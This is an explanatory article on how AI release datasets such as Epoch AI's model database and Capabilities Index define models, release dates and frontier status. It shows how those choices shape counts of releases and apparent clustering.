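# How datasets record AI model releases and decide which models count as frontier

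## What a release dataset has to decide

A release dataset is a list of AI models in which each row, or *release event*, gives a developer, a model or version, and a date. Researchers, journalists and officials use such lists to find out when a given model came out and how many frontier models came out in a given period. "Frontier" is the usual word for the most advanced models of their time, though people often mean different things by it.

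A release dataset has to decide what counts as one model, which date to use for its release, and which models to include. Each decision has several defensible answers. OpenAI presented its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June 2026 and opened them to all customers on 9 July, so two careful people can date the same models thirteen days apart. Counts also vary widely. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), has a timeline of significant model releases with four entries for 2025, while another chapter counts 95 "notable" models for the same year. Segreto's *The Release Clock* counts 24 flagship releases from seven companies.

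### What counts as one model

According to Xinhua's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 AI model family* (2026), GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, for everyday work; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. A dataset could give the family one row, because OpenAI launched the models together under one version number, or three rows, because they differ in cost and ability and customers choose between them. OpenAI also introduced a "max" setting, which gives the model longer to reason, and an "ultra" setting, which coordinates several agents in parallel. In principle, each setting could also have its own row.

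Most datasets leave out some versions of a model. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, plots only the highest-scoring setting of each model in its *AI Trends* charts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, usually keeps only the model in each family that used the most computation in training. These choices can change the number of releases reported. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (17 July 2026) counts GPT-5.6 from OpenAI as one launch, alongside Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI, Muse Spark 1.1 from Meta and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The chart in the same post shows six new entries because it lists three versions of GPT-5.6, Sol, Terra and Luna, separately.

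Version numbers raise a similar problem. A *point release* is an updated version of an existing line, such as a move from 5.4 to 5.5, and some point releases bring larger gains than some releases with a new whole number. *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relayed a CNBC report, reports that four companies released five models over three days in the first week of September 2026: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on Tuesday, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on Wednesday, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. A list that admits only new whole-number versions would include only GPT-6 Astra from that group.

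### Which date stands for the release

A model usually reaches the public in stages. The developer announces it, often with a paper or a *system card*, a document that sets out the model's test results, risks and safeguards. Some users may then get a preview. Next, outside developers get access through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs call the model. The model reaches *general availability* when it is open to all customers and no longer carries a preview, beta or experimental label. Finally, the developer may post the *weights*, the trained parameters that let anyone with enough hardware run the model themselves. Developers skip or merge stages, and sometimes change their order.

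Which of these days to use depends on what the list is for.

The *announcement date* suits questions about competitors and markets, since rivals and investors can act on news of a model that they cannot yet use. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025, major US technology stocks temporarily lost more than a trillion dollars in value amid concern that more efficient training would upset existing business models, according to Stanford HAI. Investors reacted to the model's performance relative to costlier systems, which they could read about without running it. However, the episode is not a clean test of the announcement's effect, because DeepSeek announced the model and published the weights on the same day.

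Outsiders can examine a developer's reported scores and safety tests from the date its paper or system card is published. For many academic models, this is the only date on record.

Previews are harder to use because the word covers very different degrees of access. Some are open to anyone, but the GPT-5.6 preview went to a "small group of trusted partners" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*).

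The *API date* is when independent developers can start building on a model and anyone with an account can test the company's claims. The general availability date is better for studying customers, revenue or effects on work, because ordinary users and cautious businesses often wait until then.

The *weights date* matters most to researchers who want to study a model's internals or modify it, and to anyone worried about misuse, since a developer cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded. Many models never have a weights date. Stanford HAI lists 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 as available only through an API.

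GPT-5.6 went through several of these stages in two weeks. On 26 June, *OpenAI details what to expect from the three new models* (Schenck, 2026) reported that the preview had started and that all three models were due over the coming weeks. OpenAI had delayed the wider rollout at the US government's request, over cybersecurity concerns. On 8 July, *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* (Moon, 2026) reported that wide access would begin the next day. On 9 July the models became available in ChatGPT, the API and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Xinhua added that the rollout would take another 24 hours, so some customers presumably first saw them on 10 July. The Platformer column *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* went by access, describing GPT-5.6 as one of two notable models that "became available for use" that Thursday. The columnist had just said that the only important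 question about a new model lately was whether the Trump administration would let anyone use it.

The choice of date also affects which releases appear close together. The eight days that Artificial Analysis described, from Grok 4.5 on 8 July to Kimi K3 on 16 July, included four launches. Dating GPT-5.6 by its announcement instead would leave three launches in that period and a fourth twelve days before them. Some datasets mix different kinds of date. Epoch AI's model database, for instance, has a single column for the date of publication, announcement or release.

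### Which models count as frontier

Besides definitions of its rows and dates, a dataset needs an *inclusion rule*, a test for which models to include. A list of every AI model would be of little use for measuring the pace at the frontier. The common rules fall into four types.

Some rules for deciding which models count as frontier use training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. They may set a fixed FLOP threshold, as several laws do, or compare each model with the largest of its time.

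A dataset can also admit only record-setting models, those that score higher on a chosen index than every model before them. Epoch AI publishes a list of this kind for its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Tunguz (2026) used the same idea in *The AI Colander* to measure turnover and found that the average frontier model keeps its lead for 41 days.

Some looser definitions count models close to the leader as frontier, even if they don't beat it. In July, Artificial Analysis treated models scoring above 50 on its Intelligence Index as frontier models. The best model at the time scored 60.

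The last family relies on the developer's reputation or on editorial judgement. Segreto's count covers seven named companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot), and the four-entry timeline in the *AI Index Report* lists releases its editors considered significant.

The number of July launches that count as frontier depends on the rule. Four were close enough to the leader to qualify, but none set a record, because Claude Fable 5 had held first place since 9 June and GPT-5.6 Sol, at 59, fell one point short. Segreto's seven companies include all four developers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies a stricter rule in one version of its data, taking only mainline numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which would leave only GPT-5.6. A rule based on training computation is the hardest to apply, because leading American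 developers no longer report that figure and list-keepers have to work from estimates.

A dataset also has to decide whether its threshold for frontier models stays fixed or rises over time. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would pass different computation thresholds. They started from about 30 publicly available models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in April 2025, and their median forecast for the end of 2028 was 165, with each year adding more than the one before. With the same projected growth in computing but a relative threshold, which admits any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, the median forecast stayed at 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. A fixed benchmark score has the same weakness as a fixed number of FLOP, because more models will pass it as the technology improves.

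### Cadence and apparent clustering

*Cadence* is the pace of releases, measured as events per period or days between successive events. *Apparent clustering* means releases that fall close together in a dataset, whatever the cause. An invented example shows how much both depend on the dataset's rules.

Suppose five flagship models come out in 2026, on 12 January, 9 February, 16 March, 13 April and 12 May. The releases span 120 days and have four gaps between them, so the average gap is 30 days. If the dataset also includes two minor models, a small variant on 19 March and a point release on 28 April, the same 120 days contain six gaps and the average falls to 20 days. Two releases now fall in the same week, on Monday 16 March and Thursday 19 March, whereas the closest flagship releases were four weeks apart.

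| Rule | Gaps in days | Average gap | Shortest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five flagships, by access date | 28, 35, 28, 29 | 30 | 28 |
| The same five plus two minor models | 28, 35, 3, 25, 15, 14 | 20 | 3 |
| Five flagships, one by announcement date | 28, 35, 4, 53 | 30 | 4 |

The bottom row of the table changes the date of the 13 April model to 20 March, without adding any models. It assumes that the developer had announced the model on that earlier date. The average gap stays the same, but a same-week pair appears, this time between two flagships.

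The arithmetic behind this is short. The average gap equals the time from the first release to the last, divided by one less than the number of releases:

average gap = (last date − first date) / (*n* − 1)

Adding any row between the first and last dates therefore shortens the average gap, regardless of the model's exact release date or importance. The average also doesn't show whether releases are bunched together, so checking for that requires looking at the individual gaps.

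Some releases will fall close together even if companies pay no attention to one another. If there are 24 releases a year, Segreto's figure for 2025, and each is equally likely to fall in any of 52 weeks, the chance that at least two share a week is above 99 percent. One week with several releases is therefore weak evidence that companies are reacting to one another, though a dozen such weeks in a year would be harder to explain by chance.

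### Counts as evidence of a race

People cite these counts and clusters as evidence of how hard AI companies are racing, which matters for policy because a company in a hurry may cut short its safety testing. In the summer of 2026, press accounts of the pace changed with almost every batch of releases. Euronews published *OpenAI, Meta and xAI unleash flurry of new AI models this week* (2026) on 8 July. By 19 August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, was comparing the frontier to a Formula 1 race under a yellow flag, with the drivers slowed behind a safety car. Two weeks later, during the crowded September week, The Business Index published *AI's Biggest Labs Are Racing So Fast Buyers Can't Keep Up* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that all the companies were speeding up, according to 凤凰网. On 22 September, Campbell (2026) reported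 another pair of announcements in *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models*, under the subheading "I thought we were supposed to be slowing down the frontier."

Over a week or a month, one or two rows in a dataset can determine whether work at the frontier looks frantic or idle, though any of these readings may have been right about the mood inside the companies.

Even over full years, datasets can show different trends. Segreto found 8 flagship releases in 2023, counting from March, with an average gap of 38 days; 12 in 2024, 29 days apart; 24 in 2025, 14 days apart; and 23 in the first half of 2026, about 8 days apart. By this count, the pace doubled between 2024 and 2025. The *AI Index Report*, which takes its notable models from Epoch AI's database, shows a slight fall, from 98 in 2024 to 95 in 2025. Part of that fall may disappear as Epoch AI adds models that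 were missing when the report's editors copied the database in February 2026. Even then, the two series would measure different things. Segreto counts the main products of seven companies, while Epoch AI also covers universities and many smaller developers, and includes models for reasons such as citations or historical importance.

The number of releases in a dataset can also affect measurements of AI progress. In its study of whether AI capabilities have accelerated, Epoch AI warned that more frequent releases can mechanically look like faster progress. To guard against this, it prepared its data in four ways, including one limited to record-setting models, one limited to named releases from three developers, and a daily series that interpolates linearly between records. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four capability measures, and that broad conclusion held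 for all four versions of the data.

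## Epoch AI's model database: one publication date and a frontier set by training computation

Epoch AI describes its database of AI models as the largest public one of its kind. The database began as data for a study of how much computation goes into training AI systems, and many of its rules still suit that purpose better than they suit measuring how often models are released.

### From 123 systems to 3,731

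Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, assembled the original list of 123 milestone systems, which went back to 1952, and gave a figure for the computation used to train each. An earlier study of 15 systems had found training computation doubling every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, while a follow-up that added seven newer models found a doubling time of more than two years from 2018 to 2020. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of roughly six months for 2010 to 2022, and attributed the disagreement partly to the others' limited data. A one-month difference in a model's release date hardly matters on a chart that spans seventy years.

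The list has grown about thirtyfold since then. Epoch AI counted 3,545 models on 13 June 2026 and 3,731 on 27 November. Not all of the 186 added models are new releases, because Epoch AI also adds older models when its staff later judge them notable.

Epoch AI finds new models through a weekly automated Google search and through staff who follow news coverage, company announcements and benchmark results. The most prominent releases usually appear in the database within days, and Epoch AI aims to add major models within two weeks. Less prominent ones can take months. Staff often add a model without its training computation and fill in an estimate later. A count of models for the past month will therefore probably rise, and that month's figures may change again as missing estimates are added.

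### One field for three kinds of date

The database's single date column is headed "Publication date", which Epoch AI defines as "the publication, announcement, or release date of the model". The definition gives no order of preference among the three, and Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, last edited in February 2024, already had the same wording. Both 26 June and 9 July 2026 would be correct entries for GPT-5.6. A separate field records whether people can download a model's weights or use it through an API, but not when that access began, so a user can't rebuild a list of API dates from the database alone. (Epoch's Capabilities Index has its own version dates.)

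When Epoch AI knows only the year and month of a model's publication, it enters the 15th of that month, and when it knows only the year, it enters 1 July. As a result, 3,718 of the 3,731 models have a full date, but some of those dates are placeholders.

A filler date of the 15th can be wrong by up to 16 days, and one of 1 July by up to six months. If three models came out on 4, 13 and 27 March, but the surviving sources gave only the month, the database would place all three on 15 March. The real gaps of 9 and 14 days would both become zero.

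Filler dates don't affect yearly counts. Using the 15th for an unknown day doesn't affect monthly counts either, but models with an unknown month are all counted in July, which inflates the third-quarter total. Both kinds of filler distort daily and weekly counts. Epoch AI documents no field that marks a date as filler, so a real release date of 15 March looks the same as a filler one. An analyst can compare the number of rows dated the 15th with the numbers for the 14th and 16th, and 1 July with the days around it, then check any excess against the linked sources.

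The exact release day is nearly always public for recent flagship models from large companies, so filler dates presumably fall mostly on older and more obscure models. The mixture of announcement and access dates is a bigger problem for anyone studying clusters of frontier releases, because it affects those models directly.

### What makes a model notable

To enter the database, a model must have reliable documentation, learn from data, and have been trained. The last requirement excludes a historically important theoretical work on neural reinforcement systems, because nobody had trained the model it described. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning machines, is included even though it has no dedicated paper.

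Within the database, Epoch AI marks some models as notable. According to its documentation of June 2026, any one of these is enough:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
- more than a million monthly users;
- the best performance of its time on a task of genuine interest, usually shown on a recognised benchmark;
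- historical significance of an equivalent level;
- equal notability on some other ground, at the discretion of Epoch AI's staff.

A benchmark counts as recognised if it has 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Staff can also accept other evidence. For example, they treated GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model, as the state of the art because its developers had compared it with rival forecasts on a weather database. The notable subset therefore includes both weather models and chatbots, so a user interested in competition between chatbot companies has to filter by field and developer first.

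The cost threshold is $1 million until the most expensive model costs more than $100 million, after which it is 1 percent of that model's cost. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) put the cost of GPT-4, the most expensive model then known, at $40 million, counting energy and the share of the hardware's value that training used up, so the $1 million threshold applied. The same paper projected that the highest cost would reach about $1 billion by the start of 2027, which would raise the threshold to $10 million. A $5 million model could then fail the cost test in 2027, even though a model with the same cost could have passed in 2024.

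A paper needs years to collect 5,000 citations, so a model can become notable long after its release. The database then counts it under the year it was released. Commercial models released without a paper have to qualify in some other way.

Epoch AI prefers to record the version of a model family trained with the most computation, and it applies the same preference to checkpoints from a single training run. It includes other versions only if they are notable in their own right. According to the 2024 guide, including every version would give a family introduced together too much weight in statistics about model design. This approach is convenient for counting releases when a company launches three sizes on one day. It is less convenient when a smaller, cheaper version comes out months later, because the database may omit it even if customers treat it as a new product.

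Counts of models also depend on whether they include updated versions of existing ones. The database names a base model for 709 rows, so many fine-tuned versions have their own rows. Yet Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted only new training runs, and treated DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. On that basis it found 70 notable models for 2023, while Stanford HAI, working from the same database in March 2025, reported 105. Some of the difference may come from the two teams using different copies of the database, but a couple of months of additions would not easily explain a gap of a third of Stanford HAI's total.

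### How large each subset is

The figures for 27 November 2026 show how much the choice of subset matters.

| Subset | Models | Share of database |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 3,731 | 100% |
| With a figure for training computation | 1,429 | 38% |
| Meeting a notability criterion | 1,128 | 30% |
| Possibly above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 521 | 14% |
| Flagged as frontier | 138 | 4% |

The subsets overlap but are not neatly nested. The 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP threshold is fixed, like those in several laws, so the models above it include many that are not considered leading. The frontier flag compares each model with those that existed when it was released, so a system from the 1960s can qualify even if a modern phone could exceed its training computation in an instant. The whole database contains 27 times as many models as the frontier subset.

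### The top-N rule

Epoch AI calls a model frontier if it ranked among the top *N* by training computation at its release. In symbols, model *i* qualifies when

number of models *j* with *t*<sub>j</sub> ≤ *t*<sub>i</sub> and *C*<sub>j</sub> > *C*<sub>i</sub> is less than *N*,

where *t* is the publication date and *C* the training computation. Later models can't take the status away. Since the date enters the formula, an error in it can change which models qualify as well as when they appear.

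This example assumes that only six models exist, with figures taken from Epoch AI's list of very large training runs. The six are OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o and one model each from Inflection, Google, Nvidia and xAI.

| Model | Release | Computation (10<sup>25</sup> FLOP) | Rank at release | Rank if GPT-4o has no figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inflection-2 | November 2023 | 1.0 | 2 | 2 |
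| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 | 2 | – |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 1.8 | 4 | 3 |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | 3.0 | 3 | 2 |

A top-2 rule includes GPT-4, Inflection-2, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and GPT-4o. A top-3 rule adds Grok-2. Inflection-2 used the least training computation of the six models, but it qualifies under both rules because only GPT-4 had used more by November 2023. It would have ranked last if Inflection had released it in September 2024.

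If nobody had yet estimated GPT-4o's computation, Grok-2 would replace it in the top-2 list and Nemotron-4 340B would replace it in the top-3 list. The totals would stay at four and five, but the frontier would have different members and different gaps between them. Once an estimate for GPT-4o arrived, the replacement in each list would drop out, even though nothing about that model had changed.

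When Epoch AI took a copy of the database on 7 January 2025 for a study of Chinese models, it still had no training computation estimate for GPT-4o, released almost eight months earlier. Estimates were also missing for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and some other models of particular interest. The researchers estimated 11 of the missing values from benchmark scores, but kept them out of the main dataset because they considered them too speculative.

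The choice of *N* has very little effect on the estimated growth rate of frontier training computation, which the rule was meant to measure. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI tried every value from 5 to 20 and found that this computation had grown by a factor of between 5.15 and 5.44 a year since 2010. A later test with 5, 10 and 15 also gave stable trends. These results do not establish that release cadence is equally stable, because two lists can show the same growth in computation while one contains far more releases. Any model that ranks between sixth and tenth at its release is excluded when *N* falls from 10 to 5.

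Using a different kind of rule can also change the trend. In their 2022 paper, the researchers counted a model as large if its training computation was far enough above the average for a two-year window. They set the cutoff at 0.76 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale to match their intuition about which models were at the frontier. Applied to the 2024 data, this definition gave growth of 3.7 times a year, compared with 5.3 times a year for the top 10 models.

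### Definitions that changed between pages

Epoch AI has since lowered *N*, and its pages have also been inconsistent about citations. In September 2025, the database's main page, *Data on AI Models*, defined the frontier as the top 10 models. The accompanying documentation, *Data on AI Models* (2025), used the same definition in June 2026, as did the main page in late July. By 8 October, the main page had switched to the top 5.

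| Date | Page | Frontier | Highly cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Database guide | – | 1,000 |
| 18 September 2025 | Main page | Top 10 | 1,000 |
| 13 June 2026 | Inclusion criteria | – | 5,000 |
| 19 June 2026 | Documentation overview | Top 10 | – |
| 28 July 2026 | Main page | Top 10 | 1,000 |
| 8 October 2026 | Main page | Top 5 | 1,000 |
| 23 November 2026 | Main page | Top 5 | 1,000 |
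| 27 November 2026 | Records page | Top 5 | – |

The current frontier rule is thus the top 5, and the 138 flagged models should be read as meeting that rule. The citation threshold is less certain. It is probably 5,000, because that figure appears in the detailed criteria and again in their worked examples. The main page's sentence about 1,000 citations closely follows the 2024 guide and may be out of date. Kumar and Manning still quoted 1,000 from the documentation in April 2025, so Epoch AI seems to have raised the number after that. As of May 2026, its changelog listed a clarification of the frontier criterion from a year earlier but no new citation threshold.

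Someone who wants a stable series can avoid part of this problem by saving a dated copy of the file and applying a chosen *N* to the computation column, but missing values in that column are harder to fix.

### Closed models and missing computation

When developers publish enough detail, the estimates are fairly reliable. For Meta's Llama 2 70B, Epoch AI multiplied six operations by 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens (word fragments in the training text), which gives 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. A second calculation, based on the hours Meta's chips ran and the speed they reached, gives 7.7 × 10<sup>23</sup>. The two methods use different information, and their results differ by less than 10 percent.

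Neither method works if the company discloses no parameters, data or hardware. Epoch AI then sometimes infers computation from benchmark performance. For each benchmark, its researchers fit a curve through models with known computation and use it to estimate the computation that matches the model's score. They then take the median of these estimates across benchmarks. They tested the method by hiding the known figures one at a time and estimating each one. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times the true value.

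An ordinary error of that size could change the table of six models. GPT-4o's 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is an estimate from benchmarks, and dividing it by 2.2 gives about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>. At its release, GPT-4o would then rank behind both Gemini 1.0 Ultra and GPT-4, outside the top 2.

Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which spend extra computation while answering, because their scores may relate differently to training computation. Of the 33 models on its list of those it believed had passed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, eight had no estimate of training computation, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch included them because of their performance and their developers' resources. This evidence can be enough to place a model above a fixed threshold, but not to rank it against other models.

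A model's rank may be uncertain even when the database lists its training computation. Epoch AI labels its estimates "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative", meaning accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. If frontier computation grows about fivefold a year, a factor of 30 equals roughly two years of growth. A speculative estimate could therefore be too imprecise to distinguish a leading model from one two years behind.

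In practice, the flag identifies models in the top 5 among those whose training computation Epoch AI could establish or estimate. A closed model without a flag may have used too little computation to qualify, or Epoch AI may have no figure for it. Unless staff fill such gaps by judgement, the frontier subset will favour companies that disclose their training details, and a period with few new frontier models may reflect secrecy at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google rather than a slowdown in their releases.

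### How the AI Index inherits these choices

Stanford HAI's *AI Index* uses the notable subset, so the delays and the notability criteria directly affect its yearly counts, but the missing computation figures don't. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) used a copy of the database from 17 March 2025, and the 2026 edition used one from 12 February 2026. The counts changed substantially between editions, and both carry a note that counts may not match the previous year's report because Epoch AI keeps adding new and historic models.

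| Year of release | Notable models, 2025 edition | Notable models, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 51 | 37 |
| 2020 | 54 | 50 |
| 2022 | 86 | 91 |
| 2023 | 105 | 119 |
| 2024 | 61 | 98 |
| 2025 | – | 95 |

In the 2025 edition, the number of notable models fell by 42 percent between 2023 and 2024. Stanford HAI tentatively suggested larger training runs, more complex technology and the difficulty of finding new approaches as possible causes, and added that Epoch AI might have overlooked models from some countries. Eleven months later, the recorded fall for the same period was only 18 percent.

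The slight fall from 2024 to 2025 in the 2026 edition has the same weakness, since its copy of the database dates from only six weeks after the end of 2025. A fairer comparison uses the first count for each year, which rose by more than half, from 61 for 2024 to 95 for 2025. Even that may overstate the increase, since Epoch AI could have become better at finding models in the meantime.

Researchers who know the database allow for this. Kumar and Manning fitted their forecast to models from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024 because the data for that year were probably incomplete. In its 2025 forecast, Epoch AI said that gaps in the data explained most of an apparent decline since 2021 in the number of notable models with known training computation. Smaller models in particular may not qualify as notable until they gain citations or users.

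The counts for every year from 2016 to 2020 fell between editions. A higher citation threshold could explain this, because papers from those years with a few thousand citations would no longer meet it. Corrections to individual rows may also have contributed, but late additions can't explain a fall. Neither edition gives a reason.

The notability rule also affects the totals for the leading companies. Segreto counts 24 flagship releases from seven companies in 2025, while the 2026 *AI Index* counts 53 notable models from the same companies that year, 19 of them from OpenAI.

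## Epoch's Capabilities Index: version dates and models that set a record

A frontier based on training computation is hard to track when companies keep secret how much they used. Epoch AI also ranks models by their test results, using its Capabilities Index (ECI). The index's table dates each tested version, so it can serve as a release dataset in which the frontier models are those that set a record score.

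### How the index compares models

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years. Once the leading models score close to 100 percent, it can no longer distinguish between them, and a harder replacement may be so hard that older models score nothing. The index addresses this by linking benchmarks through models that were tested on several of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes the approach in detail.

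The statistics come from educational testing, where they allow comparisons between students who sat different exams. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark, as a fraction of the maximum, is

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−α(*C* − *D*)</sup>),

where *C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model should score 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should therefore score 39 percent on WeirdML and 25 percent on ARC-AGI, while one with an ECI of 150 should score 59 and 72 percent. ARC-AGI is better at separating models near its own level, and worse at separating those far above or below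 it.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the recorded scores. This allows it to compare models that share no benchmark. Suppose model A took only an easy test, model B took only a hard test, and both scored 50 percent. Model C took both tests, scoring 80 percent on the easy one and 50 percent on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, C's scores imply that the hard test is about 14 points more difficult than the easy one. B is then about 14 points more capable than A, even though they had the same score.

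The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores have meaning. Epoch doesn't use release dates to calculate the scores, so a wrong date can't change a model's score, but it can change whether that score counts as a record.

According to Epoch AI's current list, *Included benchmarks*, the index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, none of them from before 2023. Some of the scores come from Epoch AI's own tests and others from public leaderboards or developers' reports. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent to be included, so a new release may have to wait. A very strong model could also be left out for a time if it scored above 90 percent on nearly every benchmark.

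### What the 90% intervals mean

The published ECI score is the mean of a range of plausible values. Its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of that range, so if the statistical model is right, there is a 90% chance that the AI model's capability lies within it. The interval accounts for noisy and missing scores, but not for the possibility that the benchmarks test the wrong skills or that a developer tuned a model to do well on them.

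Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval under the current method because their scores are fixed. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two.

In the data Epoch AI used for a 1 September 2026 analysis, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.48 (interval 159.33 to 165.76) and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.71 (interval 158.95 to 164.88). The 0.77-point gap is small next to the intervals, which are each about six points wide and mostly overlap. This overlap doesn't prove that the models are equal, since both scores depend on the same estimates of benchmark difficulty and their errors tend to move together. A proper comparison would need an interval for the difference between the scores, which the table doesn't include.

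### Versions, settings and two dates

Each row of the table behind the index represents one version of a model tested at one setting. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, has separate rows for its maximum setting, no reasoning, and limits of 32,000, 64,000 and 120,000 reasoning tokens. A model can also have several rows because different hosting companies ran it.

These rows all show the same ECI because Epoch AI uses only the model's best score on each benchmark, whatever the setting. The ECI may combine a mathematics score from one setting with a coding score from another, so customers might not get that overall performance from any single setting. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an outside reanalysis, scores each setting separately. This is useful for comparing settings, but anyone using it to count releases would first have to merge each model's settings.

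Epoch AI says it merges rows only if they have the same name and release day. The May, August and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o therefore count as three models. This lets an update under an old name set a record, but an update can also score lower than its predecessor, as the June 2023 version of GPT-4 did. The table does not always follow the rule. It combines an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 25 March 2025 with a preview version dated 31 March, and gives both the same score.

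Unlike the main model database, the table has two date columns. "Version release date" belongs to the particular version tested, while "Publication date" often belongs to the model line as a whole. They agree for most recent models, but not for all of these:

| Tested version | Version release date | Publication date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 14 March 2023 | 15 March 2023 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 20 November 2024 | 13 May 2024 |
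| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 5 December 2024 |
| Grok 3 | 9 April 2025 | 17 February 2025 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 2 February 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 |

The version date is usually the better choice for a list of record-setters, because the score belongs to that version. Using the publication date for GPT-4o's November update would credit OpenAI with the result six months early. But the version date isn't always the date of an API release. Grok 4.3 Beta has a version date of 17 April 2026, although the table lists its access as hosted, with no API.

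### The record rule and how long leaders last

The ECI frontier consists of record-setting models. In symbols, model *i* sets a record when

*C*<sub>i</sub> > *C*<sub>j</sub> for every model *j* with *t*<sub>j</sub> < *t*<sub>i</sub>,

where *t* is the version release date. This resembles Epoch AI's top-*N* rule for training computation, with *N* set to 1 and capability in place of computation. If several models beat all the earlier ones on the same day, the September list keeps only the highest scorer. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro both outscored the previous leader on 23 April 2026, for example, but only GPT-5.5 Pro is on the list.

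A model's lead lasts from its release to the release of the next record-setter. In a 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 to 29 February 2024. The end date is the one Epoch AI uses for the release of Claude 3 Opus, and it is open to dispute. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead at 98 days, followed by o1-mini at 96 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 84. Epoch AI counted 17 leaders after GPT-4, up to June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

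The comparison starts with GPT-4 because results for earlier models are sparse. A model released before 2023 may have led for longer, though Epoch AI considers this unlikely.

Applying the record rule to the data of 1 September 2026 gives this list:

| Model | Version date used | ECI | Gain over previous leader | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.19 | – | 352 |
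| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.51 | 0.32 | 40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April) | 9 April 2024 | 127.61 | 1.10 | 34 |
| GPT-4o (May) | 13 May 2024 | 128.80 | 1.19 | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.00 | 1.20 | 84 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.64 | 6.64 | 96 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.67 | 6.03 | 104 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March) | 31 March 2025 | 144.63 | 1.96 | 16 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.06 | 2.43 | 55 |
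| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 147.51 | 0.45 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | 2.49 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.29 | 0.29 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.06 | 2.77 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.07 | 2.01 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.22 | 1.15 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.55 | 2.33 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.71 | 3.16 | 47 |
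| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.48 | 0.77 | 84 by 1 September |

The median completed lead after GPT-4 is 48 days, consistent with Epoch AI's figure of seven weeks. Including GPT-4 raises the mean from 52 days to 70 but barely changes the median.

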